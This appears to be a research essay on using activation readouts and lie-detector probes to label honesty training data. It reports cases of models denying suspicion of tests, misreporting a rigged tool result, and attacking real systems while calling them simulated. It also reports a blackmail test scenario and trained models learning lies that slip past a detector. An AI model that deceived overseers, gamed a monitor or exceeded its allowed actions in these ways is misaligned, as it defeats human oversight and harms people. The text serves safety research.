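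The third possibility is that the readout is false, since decoders sometimes make things up. The fourth is that the activation represents the idea of a test, but the model doesn't believe it is in one, or doesn't use the idea. Someone reading about an affair and a planned shutdown might think of a thriller plot without suspecting that the emails are fake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it hard to design a grader that could distinguish decoded text about being tested from text that merely described a task's format. Their final grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. It therefore classifies descriptions much as people do, but the descriptions themselves could still be false.

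The same label teaches different things in each case.

| Why they conflict | If training rewards the denial | If training rewards an admission |
|---|---|---|
| The model is lying | It learns that lying pays when the transcript can't expose it | It learns to report what it knows |
| The model is sincere but can't recover the earlier state | It keeps saying what it believes, and the report stays inaccurate | It learns to say what it doesn't believe or to guess from the emails, though it might learn to find the state |
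| The readout is false | It keeps an honest and accurate answer | It learns to make false confessions |
| The activation represents the idea, but the model doesn't believe or use it | It keeps an accurate answer, unless the question also covered passing thoughts | It learns to report ideas as beliefs |

An admission is clearly the right label only if the model is lying. If the model is sincere, experiments by Li, Phuong and Tan suggest that rewarding it for true statements it doesn't believe does little for its honesty. False confessions also make later tests harder to interpret. If a model has learned to say it suspected a test whenever someone asks, its answers no longer help researchers find out which tests were realistic. But always rewarding the denial reinforces the lies that a text judge can't catch, so the developer needs to know how common those lies are.

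### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 denials are lies and the other 950 are sincere and correct. Let π be the share of lies, t the detector's true positive rate and f its false positive rate. The share of its flags that are right is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

A detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers will flag 40 lies and, on average, 9.5 honest denials, so about 81% of its flags are right. The last column of the table shows how many labels would be wrong if the developer rewarded an admission when the detector flags a denial and rewarded the denial when it doesn't.

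| Detector | Lies flagged | Honest denials flagged | Flags that are right | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 81% | 19.5 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% | 57.5 |
| Right about 82% of lies and 82% of honest denials | 41 | 171 | 19% | 180 |
| No detector, every denial rewarded | 0 | 0 | – | 50 |

With a false positive rate of 5%, following the detector produces more wrong labels than ignoring it, but fewer of them reward lies. Ignoring the detector rewards 50 lies, while following it rewards 10 lies and teaches 47.5 false confessions. A developer who thinks rewarding a lie is much worse than teaching a false confession might accept that tradeoff, but 171 false confessions would be harder to justify.

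The third detector is modelled on a judge that Cooney and colleagues tested on models trained to lie. The judge read the models' written reasoning and had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above that of any detector using activations. A detector with the same balanced accuracy could also catch fewer lies and raise fewer false alarms, or more of both.

Developers can lower the false positive rate by moving the cut-off, but the detector then catches fewer lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tests cut-offs that catch between 60% and 99% of lies and reports the false positive rate for each. If one denial in 20 is a lie, a flag is more likely right than wrong only when the false positive rate is less than one nineteenth of the true positive rate. For a detector that catches 80% of lies, that limit is about 4.2%.

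How often the detector's flags are correct also depends on where the denials come from. Suppose the decoder's readings, 26% on the coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations, were the true rates of suspicion, and the model denied suspicion every time. If the detector flagged 80% of false denials and 5% of true ones, about 85% of its flags would be correct on the benchmark, but at most 14% would be correct in ordinary conversations.

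A second source of evidence can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Before any flag, the odds of a lie are 1 to 19. The same detector is 16 times as likely to flag a lie as an honest denial, so a flag raises the odds to 16 to 19, a probability of 46%. A flag from a second, equally good tool with independent errors would multiply the odds by 16 again, to 256 to 19, or 93%. But if the second tool makes the same mistakes as the first, its flag adds no information. Two decoders reading the same activation could easily share a mistake, such as treating the topic of testing as a belief about being tested. A developer should therefore look for a second source whose errors have different causes.

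### The tool result that Claude misreported

During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Its system prompt said that the user couldn't see the tool's output but told the model to report results accurately.

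Anthropic describes the investigation in the system card for Opus 4.6, its published account of the model's testing. The first analysis found activity in features for bugs and deception. A feature is a direction in the activations that represents a concept. The investigators therefore looked into whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose. If they had used that first reading as a label, "yes" would have been labeled the correct answer when the model was asked whether it meant to deceive the user.

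They then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much earlier features contribute to a particular output. In the graph, the tool's result promoted an answer ending in 92, but the answer ending in 91 that the model had worked out while reading the problem had a stronger effect. The model seems to have copied its own earlier answer. The features for deception became active only after it had written 491. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found references to deception in the decoded text at the misreported answer but not before it.

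The model does seem to have noticed the discrepancy afterwards. When the investigators had it write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The honest answer therefore depends on what the model is asked. The tool returned 492, according to its log, whatever the model says. The available evidence suggests that the model probably didn't plan to mislead the user when it chose 491, but probably registered afterwards that its report was wrong. A decoded description applies to one token, while a question about intentions may cover a whole episode, so the developer has to check that they refer to the same moment.

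The attribution graph was a useful second tool because it traced how the answer came about, while a decoder describes one activation and doesn't show which earlier computation led to it. But the graph is also an estimate, and it covers only one transcript. Other misreported results could have different causes.

### Testing whether readings follow suspicion

Logs don't record whether a model suspected it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions that should make suspicion more or less likely and checked whether the readings changed as expected.

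They first compared 16 evaluations with real use, including coding sessions, ordinary conversations, and conversations flagged as harmful. The flagged conversations are a harder check because they resemble the unpleasant situations in many safety tests. The decoder indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced it.

The researchers treat the 4% rate in coding sessions (two of 50) as a rough noise level. If false readings were equally common on the coding benchmark with a 26% rate, they would account for at most about four of every 26 readings. On an evaluation with a rate barely above 5%, they could account for most of the readings. With only 50 sessions, the actual noise level could be well above or below 4%.

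They also had Claude rewrite the user's prompts in 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Readings of suspicion fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

In the third test, the researchers steered the model. They took the difference between its activations on two matched prompts, only one of which included a statement that the model was being tested, and added or subtracted this difference while the model worked. Adding it increased the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced them.

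These results are good evidence that the decoder's reports of suspicion aren't random, but weaker evidence that the model believed it was in a test. Rewriting a chemistry question as a casual message also makes it look less like an exam, so a decoder that detected only the exam format would produce fewer references to tests too. The steering vector came from text about testing, so adding it may introduce the topic of testing into the activations without producing a belief. A change in the model's behavior would be more convincing. If Claude blackmailed Kyle more often once the emails looked realistic, suspicion would be a plausible reason for its restraint in the original version.

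Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings to compare evaluations or conditions. They don't claim that a reading of 20% means a 20% chance that the model believes it is being tested, and they call their threshold of one token in 50 arbitrary. In the blackmail evaluation, the decoder found suspicion less often than the model voiced it, partly because the sampled tokens usually missed the short passage where the model mentioned it. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to that passage didn't show suspicion. So if the decoder finds no suspicion in this evaluation, that is poor support for the model's denial.

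### When a model insists that its surroundings are simulated

A 2026 investigation by Anthropic shows how much work it can take to establish what a model believed. An outside company had built security exercises in which Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated while taking harmful actions against real systems. Anthropic accepted that explanation in its first report. In a later assessment, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

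The model's reasoning described the surroundings as simulated for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the decoded text suggested that the surroundings were real, a possibility the nearby reasoning didn't mention. Anthropic also used the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. In sentences that described the surroundings as simulated, it found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Both results suggest unspoken doubt, but the difference in the template lens result is small.

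The investigators looked for evidence that didn't depend on activations. They showed separate copies of the model the output of each action without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the episode, the model had clearly read the evidence that way for only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but this doesn't prove that it did so at the time.

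The investigators also paused the transcript at various points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it conceded a small chance of harm, such as 10%, and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. Contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of the same belief, as Anthropic points out, but they don't show which one is honest.

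In another experiment, the investigators edited the transcript just before the model committed to a harmful plan. Adding signs of a real network raised the share of replays in which the model said the network might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It abandoned the plan completely only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. A belief that everything was simulated therefore does not explain the model's behavior very well.

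Decoded text can also mislead by describing what the model is writing. In 4% of the answers in which the model called its actions harmless, the decoder repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Such phrases may just describe the argument the model was openly making, that its surroundings were simulated, rather than reveal something it was hiding. For another model in the investigation, Anthropic found the same kind of signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on with its task. As a control, Anthropic checked answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable signal.

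Anthropic calls the interpretability results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of a hidden belief. It trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have more experience interpreting them, even though it found that wording affected the follow-up answers. A developer with thousands of disputed denials couldn't investigate each one this thoroughly, and even this investigation didn't produce a firm label for what the model believed.

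### What to do with an unresolved case

The developer can leave disputed cases out of training. With the detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest denials, dropping every flagged denial leaves 912.5 denials, of which 10 are lies, so only about 1% of the remaining labels are wrong. But this also removes the 40 lies the detector caught. If Sam Marks is right that honesty training works only on examples where the model would have lied, those were the most useful examples in the set.

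Another possibility is to reward a statement of uncertainty. Suppose the model gives a probability q that it suspected a test, and the developer's own estimate is a. Under a standard scoring rule, the average reward is

1 − a(1 − q)² − (1 − a)q²,

which is highest when q = a. If the developer sets a at 46% because that is how often the detector's flags are right, training rewards the model for saying 46% whatever it believes. A model that is certain it suspected nothing would learn to express a doubt it doesn't have, and a lying model would learn to hedge. The concessions that Mythos 5 later withdrew also suggest that a stated probability may mean little. Rewarding uncertainty makes more sense when the model's own answers vary from one wording to another, since Ren and colleagues treat such inconsistency as a sign that there is no settled belief.

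The developer can also send the case to an expensive reviewer, such as an expert or an AI agent that can rerun the episode with changes. A reviewer who examined denials at random would find one lie in every 20. Reviewing only flagged denials would turn up about one lie in every 2.2 with the detector that has a 5% false positive rate, and about one in every 5.2 even with the third detector in the table. A detector that is too inaccurate to supply labels can therefore still eliminate most of the reviews needed to find each lie.

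Even an intensive review may not find the answer. Anthropic reports that AI agents audited the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers knew had a hidden motive. Agents with a decoder but no training data found the motive in only 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without the decoder.

### Actions and internal states

A reviewer can check a model's answers about its actions much more easily, because a log can show what a tool returned, which files the model opened or whether a network connection was real. The model can often reread these facts in its transcript, so rewarding an accurate answer doesn't require it to say something it has no reason to believe. The developer can reward "the tool returned 492" without first deciding whether the original misreport was a lie.

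A log can also contradict a model's report without showing that the model was lying. Gemini's claim to be Qwen was false, but it was honest if the prompt had changed Gemini's belief. This matters less when the developer can show the model the log and ask again.

For questions about internal states, there may be no outside fact to consult. Written reasoning can settle a case in which the model openly plans to deceive, but Smith and colleagues point out that labels based only on such reasoning count every unspoken deception as harmless. Cooney and colleagues find a form of circularity in other ways of verifying the belief, because researchers must already be able to detect a lie to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Researchers can therefore collect confirmed examples only of lies that are already detectable in some way. Cooney and colleagues also think that a moderate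 signal can be enough when detectors are one of many auditing tools, but they consider using detectors to make confident claims about a model's beliefs well out of reach. Labelling a particular denial as a lie requires such a claim.

If more realistic emails changed both the readings and the model's behavior in the Kyle case, the researcher would have fairly good evidence that the model had suspected a test, but not that it could still recall the suspicion. "Yes, I suspected a test" would therefore still be a risky label. The developer could safely train on a related question, such as which details in the emails were implausible, because anyone can check the answer by reading the emails.

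## An experiment that used a lie detector to label training data

Training on a detector's labels changes the model that the detector is supposed to check. The model might become honest, or it might learn to tell the lies that the detector misses. The second outcome would be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimises it. Cundy and Gleave came closest to testing directly which outcome to expect. They used a probe to help label pairs of answers, trained language models on those labels, and counted how often the trained models lied.

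### Paired answers and two kinds of labeller

The experiment uses DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 simulated conversations that Cundy and Gleave generated with commercial language models. Each system prompt gives an AI assistant several facts, including one it has a reason to hide. For example, a faulty filter in an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. Each conversation comes with two answers, one that admits the hidden fact and one that denies it. An answer counts as deceptive if the facts in the prompt contradict it, so the researchers knew which answer in each pair was the lie, whereas nobody knows whether the denial in the Kyle case was a lie.

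Most runs used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, and some used versions with one or three billion. Cundy and Gleave set aside 5% of the pairs to fit the probe and another 5% for the final test, which left 58,500 pairs for training. The probe is a logistic regression on the middle-layer activation at the last token of an answer. It was very accurate on this dataset, with an AUC of 0.993. The researchers could set its detection rate, the share of lies it flags, by moving its cut-off. When the cut-off was set to catch more than 99% of the lies, the probe also flagged over 10% of the truthful answers.

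The experiment assumes that a developer has two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers can't recognise the lies and usually prefer them, as a customer might prefer a reassuring answer. Costly labellers, such as experts, recognise the lies and reject them, but there aren't enough experts to read everything. Experts therefore review only the answers that the lie detector flags, and the cheap labellers' opinions are used for the rest. Cundy and Gleave call this Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors, or SOLiD. They simulated both kinds of labeller with a fixed rule.

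### From rewards to labels

Under this rule, a lie that the detector misses is worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point, and a lie that it catches −1. A truthful answer keeps its point even if the detector flags it, because the expert sees that it is true. The rule then picks the preferred answer in each pair at random, with probabilities that depend on the rewards:

P(truth preferred) = e^R_t / (e^R_t + e^R_d),

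where R_t is the reward for the truthful answer and R_d the reward for the deceptive one.

An undetected lie scores one point higher than the truth, so the rule selects it with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A detected lie scores two points lower, which gives 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. Cundy and Gleave give 5% for this case, but that would require a gap of about three points. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a larger follow-up from the same group at the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the same rewards and gives 12%.

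Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers. They then used DPO on the labelled pairs in one set of runs and GRPO with groups of eight answers in the other. GRPO requires a score for each new answer the model generates, so they trained a reward model on the labelled pairs to predict which answers the labellers would prefer.

### Why lying can pay when most lies get caught

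Suppose that a model tells lies at random and that the detector catches each with probability p. The average lie then earns

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

The truth earns 1 point, and a lie chosen at random earns more on average only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies (p < 1/3). Every detector in the experiment caught more than that. At a detection rate of 57%, the average lie earns about 0.3 points, so a model that couldn't predict which lies would be caught would earn much more by telling the truth.

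However, GRPO reinforces individual answers that score above the group's average, so it can reinforce undetected lies even when lying earns less on average than telling the truth. Suppose that a model answers one question eight times, with four truthful answers and four lies, and that the detector catches two of the lies. Each truthful answer earns a reward of 1, each undetected lie 2 and each caught lie −1, for an average of 0.75. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about +0.2 for the truthful answers, −1.6 for the caught lies and +1.1 for the undetected lies, so training makes the two undetected lies much more likely.

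As caught lies become rarer, truthful answers start to score below the group average. If a later group contains four truthful answers and four lies that all pass the detector, the average reward is 1.5 and each truthful answer gets an advantage of −1. The detector might still catch 57% of the lies in DolusChat, but the reward depends on how many of the model's current lies it catches.

This only works if the lies the detector misses share a pattern that the model can learn. If the detector caught lies at random, there would be no pattern to learn and the break-even point would stay at a third. Real detectors make systematic errors. Cundy and Gleave found that their probe mostly responded to whether an answer was true, even when it was in another language or in verse, but also relied somewhat on phrasing.

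The reward model has to learn the pattern too, because it stands in for the detector during GRPO. At a detection rate of 57%, about 25,000 of the 58,500 deceptive answers in the training pairs are undetected. At 95%, only about 2,900 are, so the reward model has far fewer examples to learn from. Cundy and Gleave tested this explanation by training a second reward model on the exact points instead of the noisier preferences. As expected, models trained with it generally lied more and needed a higher detection rate to become honest. But the explanation seems incomplete. When the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies this reward model identified rose only from about 35% to 55%, while the share of lies in the trained model's answers rose from about 25% to 90%.

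### Detection rate and exploration

The table gives three results that Cundy and Gleave examined closely, each based on 100 test questions. The third column, calculated from the preference formula, shows how often the lie would win a comparison in the training data.

| Algorithm | Lies the detector caught | Comparisons the lie would win | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
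| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

In the first row, the truthful answer wins most of the comparisons, but the trained model still lies almost every time. A developer who inspected the labels before training would see that the dataset favours honesty overall. The trained model's lies also had a very high probability of passing the detector used in its training.

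With GRPO, the change from mostly honest to mostly deceptive models was abrupt. The paper places it at a detection rate of about 60% in one passage and 70 to 75% in others, so the exact threshold is uncertain. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detection rate fell and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The DPO models lied roughly as often as the training data labelled the lie as the better answer, which suggests that they learned the labellers' general preference for lies but not how to choose lies the detector would miss. Both algorithms used the same labelled pairs, and Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, since a DPO model never tries out its own answers during training.

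Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lied in about 22% of its answers, often when the prompt described outsiders forcing the assistant to lie. The drop to 8% is a real but modest improvement. The DPO model's 15% is closer to the original rate, so DPO may have done more to avoid teaching deception than to teach honesty.

### How the KL penalty holds deception back

Here the reference model for the KL penalty is the model after its first fine-tuning. In theory, a model that maximises the penalised reward changes the reference model's odds between two answers by a factor of

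e^((R₁ − R₂)/β),

where R₁ and R₂ are the answers' rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. An undetected lie leads the truth by one point. With β = 1, the odds of telling it rise by a factor of 2.7, so a lie that was rare stays rare. With β = 0.1, Cundy and Gleave's usual setting, the factor is about 22,000. Real training stops well short of this ideal, and the reward model only approximates the points, but the calculation shows how steeply the incentive depends on β.

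With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, GRPO models gave undetected deceptive answers about 90% of the time when the penalty β was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as β increased. With a detector that caught about 91%, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model trained with the weaker detector learned to score undetected lies highly, and a high β kept the GRPO model from learning to produce them. They think the stronger detector left too few undetected lies in the training data for the reward model to learn this. Changing β had no significant effect with DPO.

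A developer who relies on the penalty for honesty could lose that honesty by training harder or lowering β. Cundy and Gleave doubt that a penalty this strong is practical for the largest models, because developers keep lowering β when they train models to reason. The penalty helped because the reference model was mostly honest on DolusChat. If the reference model instead habitually denied having suspected a test, a strong penalty would help preserve those denials.

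### Changed answers rather than changed activations

The detector always read the original model's activations. It scored the prewritten answers before training began. To test a trained model, Cundy and Gleave ran its answers through the original model and applied the detector there. The trained model could therefore affect its score only by writing different text. A change in its activations alone, such as a new way of representing a lie, would not have affected the reward or the reported detection rates.

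The study therefore tests whether training on such labels changes a model's answers, but not whether it also changes the activations. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* includes one check on this, in which a probe refitted to the trained models' own activations gave the same rates of undetected deception, within the margin of error.

Even for the GRPO model that lied 93% of the time, many lies scored well above the truthful answers in the dataset. Most of its lies scored just low enough to pass the detector. A developer could catch more of them by lowering the cut-off, but this would also produce more false positives.

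If a developer graded answers about the Kyle episode using a fixed label, decoded before training, the grade wouldn't depend on the wording of the answer. Every denial would get the same grade, so the kind of selection that Cundy and Gleave observed couldn't occur. But if the reading were mistaken, the developer would also penalize every honest denial of that episode.

### When nobody can review the flagged answers

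In the main experiment, the detector selects answers for review, and an expert who is never wrong scores them. A developer has no such expert for questions about a model's internal state. A variant called SOLiD-Defer is closer to that situation because it gives every flagged answer a score of −1 without review, including truthful answers flagged by mistake.

If f is the detector's false positive rate, a truthful answer earns 1 − 2f on average. A random lie earns 2 − 3p as before, so it pays when

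p < (1 + 2f)/3.

The break-even point is still about a third when the false positive rate is 1%, but it rises to two thirds when the rate is 50%. At the higher rate, the developer needs a much better detector to make honesty the better choice.

Cundy and Gleave found that SOLiD-Defer gave results similar to the standard method at detection rates between 50% and 90%. At 95%, one of the trained models lied much more, and they suspected that the reward model had learned something about the detector from false positives. The follow-up didn't reproduce this, even though its detector, which caught 99% of lies, also flagged about half of the truthful answers. The trained models were about as honest as those trained with expert review. One reason is that, under the formula, a truthful answer scores 0 on average at those error rates and a random lie about −1, so honesty still scores higher.

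That is encouraging for developers who want to use readouts as labels, but each pair in DolusChat contains one truthful answer and one lie. When the detector flags both, both score −1 and the label is random, which adds noise without favouring either answer. Suppose a developer instead gives a model two answers to the question about Kyle, a sincere denial and a false admission, and the detector flags only the denial. The label would then favour the false admission. DolusChat has no pairs in which the lie is a confession, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often this would happen.

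Cundy and Gleave also asked whether a detector is useful when experts are available. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, their method needs expert labels for about 54,600 of some 120,000 answers. Experts who checked the same number at random would catch about 45% of the lies, which is above the break-even point, so random checks would also remove the incentive to lie. The detector is more useful when lies are rare. If one answer in ten is a lie, a detector fitted on 300 lies and catching 80% of the rest would need about 18,000 expert labels in all. The same number of random checks would catch only 15% of the lies, and the average reward for a lie would be about 1.5 points. These calculations assume that the model doesn't adapt to the detector, but the results with GRPO show that it can.

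### Recommendations and limits

Cundy and Gleave advise developers to use detectors that catch more than 90% of lies on relevant material, to prefer algorithms that explore little, such as DPO, and to strongly penalize the model for diverging from a trusted, honest model. They also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used for labelling.

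Some of this advice is hard to follow. Cooney and colleagues found that probes that worked well on prompted lies did much worse on lies instilled by training, so a developer may not have a detector that catches 90% of the relevant lies. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that, in general, algorithms that explore outperform DPO consistently, which gives developers a reason to use them.

The study covers a single dataset, in which the detector's training examples closely match the answers it labels. The simulated labellers respond only to whether an answer is a lie and whether the detector flags it, while real labellers also care about how useful an answer is. The models were small and had already been trained to be honest. Results for models with one, three and eight billion parameters varied too much to show a clear effect of size. The method could work better or worse on larger models, because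 probes tend to work better on them but their reward models may need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

### A larger follow-up

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* repeated the experiment on Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. It reproduced the main finding that detectors with high detection rates produced mostly honest models and weaker ones produced more deception. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and passed a fixed detector fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The researchers ran the largest model only once at each setting, but the trend at high detection rates doesn't depend on it. They didn't test DPO, so the evidence for its advantage still comes from the original study. The replication isn't independent,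 because Cundy and Gleave worked on both studies.

The detector probably doesn't account for all of the improvement with size. Before any training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, and the largest less than 20%. In a statistical analysis, the reference model's deceptiveness predicted the final rate of undetected deception about as well as the reward model's bias toward undetected lies did. When detection rates were 80% or lower, the reward models of larger models favoured those lies more strongly, as Cundy and Gleave had feared. The larger models still ended up more honest, apparently because they had been more honest before training.

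The follow-up also raises doubts about the original percentages. Both studies used GPT-4o to judge whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, but the follow-up gave it stricter instructions. For an eight-billion-parameter model trained with a detection rate of about 70%, GPT-4o judged 57.5% of answers deceptive under the original instructions and 74% under the stricter ones. A person reviewed the 33 disagreements without knowing which judgement was which, and sided with the stricter version in 28 of them. Cundy and Gleave's original figures, including the 8%, may therefore be somewhat too low. However, 57.5% is well below the 85% or more that they reported for similar detection rates. The two studies differ in how they control the KL penalty and how long they train the reward model, among other things, so a developer shouldn't treat any particular detection rate as a safe threshold.

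The detector was much less reliable when its training examples didn't match the answers it had to label. FAR.AI's summary of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* gives false positive rates at a detection rate of 90%. A probe fitted on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful answers with Llama and 1.9% with Qwen. Probes fitted on examples from the MASK benchmark wrongly flagged 3.7% with Llama and between 43% and 67% with Qwen. Even within DolusChat, a probe fitted on prewritten answers could flag more than half of the truthful answers that the eight-billion-parameter model had written itself. The models trained with mismatched probes were often about as honest as the others, but only because the researchers had adjusted the cut-off to keep the detection rate high, which required labelled lies of the kind they wanted to catch.

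The most worrying result for honesty training is that the detector missed most of the lies the models told without being instructed to. The researchers had two Llama models write their own deceptive answers, usually by adding an instruction to deceive. Some answers were deceptive without one, 271 of 2,979 for the eight-billion-parameter model and 122 of 2,928 for the 70-billion-parameter model. At the cut-off in use, the detector flagged only 9% and 2% of these. Both rates are far below a third, so by the break-even formula a model would earn an average of 1.7 to 1.9 points for each unprompted lie. It would gain from telling such lies without having to learn which ones the detector misses.

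The researchers don't consider the missed lies strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many were subtle and several revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. But a model that falsely denies having suspected a test does so without being told to lie, so the detection rate for unprompted lies is the relevant one.

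## What training does to the readout

Cundy and Gleave applied their lie detector only to the original model's activations. A developer who wants to check the trained model has to read new activations, and the same score may no longer mean the same thing. Goodhart's law predicts this but doesn't explain how it happens. It can happen in several ways, which need different fixes, and some of them occur even if nobody trains against the detector.

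### High scores contain more error

Suppose that a readout R measures a true quantity T, such as how honest an answer is, with an error e:

R = T + e.

If T and e are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, then the average true value among answers with a readout of r is

E[T | R = r] = μ + k(r − μ), with k = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_e²),

where μ is the average of T and the σ² terms are the variances of T and e. When the variances are equal, k is one half, so half of any apparent gain is error. Say that both variances are 1 and μ is 0, and that a model writes eight answers, of which the developer keeps the one with the highest readout. That readout averages about 2.0, but the answer's true value averages only about 1.0. Neither the model nor the tool has changed. The developer has just picked an answer whose error probably pointed upwards.

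Selection is still worthwhile here because it improves the true value, though by less than the readout indicates. The top 1% of answers would have an average readout of about 3.8 and an average true value of about 1.9.

Less of the apparent gain is real as the model's answers become more alike. The relevant σ_T² is the variance among the answers the model writes, and if training reduces it to 0.1 while σ_e² stays at 1, only 9% of the apparent gain is real. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses probes to reward a model for writing useful training tasks, describes a related difficulty. A probe could classify held-out examples well and still give almost the same reward to everything the current model wrote, so the researchers also measured how much the reward varied across the model's own output.

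Errors that are rare but large do more damage. Suppose one answer in 100 hits a blind spot that adds 10 points to its readout, regardless of how honest the answer is. Almost all of the 1% of answers with the highest readouts will then be blind-spot answers, and on average they will be hardly more honest than answers chosen at random. The undetected lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiment were errors of this kind, and reinforcement learning then made them common.

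Selection also affects a developer who only wants clear examples. If a tool scores 1,000 staged episodes for suspicion and the developer keeps the 50 highest readings, those 50 will include many of the tool's largest errors. The developer could detect this with a second tool whose errors are independent of the first's. If true suspicion and each tool's error have equal variance, the second tool's readings for the same 50 episodes would on average be only half as far above normal.

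### Drift without any pressure

A probe's weights are fixed, so it works only while the model keeps representing the property in the same way, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Dingeto fitted probes to small models and then continued training the models. Within 1,500 steps, the probes' performance had fallen to nearly chance with all three random seeds, although nothing in the training rewarded making the probes fail.

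The information was still there. Dingeto ran the same texts through the old and new versions of a model and used about 7,000 pairs of activations to fit a map

h_old ≈ A·h_new + c,

where A is a matrix and c a constant vector. With the mapped activations as input, the old probes worked as well as before in all nine cases tested, and the fitting required no labels. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the loss, so training had stretched or mixed some directions as well as turning them.

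Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often probes become less accurate after routine changes to two open models, with about two and seven billion parameters. The probes looked for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusals. Compressing a model's weights to save memory lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cases and refusal probes in 8%. Some of the fine-tuning was about refusals, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always spoil the probe for it. None of these probes was a lie detector, so the rate for honesty training is unknown.

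A map fitted without labels helped here too, repairing all 111 of the cases that needed it, out of 216. Duan, though, counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or if its AUC rose back above 0.70.

This repair can mislead in honesty training because the map treats the old and new activations for the same text as two encodings of the same state. If the old model suspected a test while reading about Kyle and the new model doesn't, a map fitted on that episode would convert the new model's activations into ones that indicate suspicion. The developer should fit the map on text that the training had no reason to affect, but such text may not show how the activations changed in the cases that matter.

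*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning models to conceal a secret word in the game of Taboo moved their activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts about the game as on neutral prompts. The researchers also applied decoders trained on the original models to the fine-tuned ones. For Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models, reconstruction was about as good as before. For Llama-3.3-70B, the fraction of variance explained fell by 0.08 on neutral prompts and by 0.31 on prompts about the game. A version of Qwen retrained on trillions of tokens of mostly code had changed so much that the old decoder was useless.

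A developer can detect this kind of failure because the reconstruction score falls, but a stable score doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are still true.

### When training improves the tool's score

A developer could retrain the decoder along with the model. This keeps the decoder from going out of date, but the decoder then learns whatever raises its reward.

Dingeto trained decoders on a very small language model that had learned stories with five changeable details, so the true content of each activation was known exactly. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The decoder's description put her in a market with a mirror, yet the reconstruction from that description scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Replacing "mirror" with another object lowered the score by 0.11, so the reconstruction depended on the false word.

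Such private codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a second reconstructor that had never seen the first pair's output. Changing a coded word affected the original reconstructor in 53 to 89% of cases but the new one in only 8 to 23%, while changing true claims still affected the new one. In one set of stories, a code used a detail that came after the point where Dingeto had taken the activation, so the activation couldn't have contained it, and the two networks were using that part of the sentence only to pass a signal.

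Larger decoders may rely less on such codes, since these models were tiny, their stories were rigid, and the Claude decoders still worked on paraphrased text. But the codes show that the standard training recipe alone can cause the problem.

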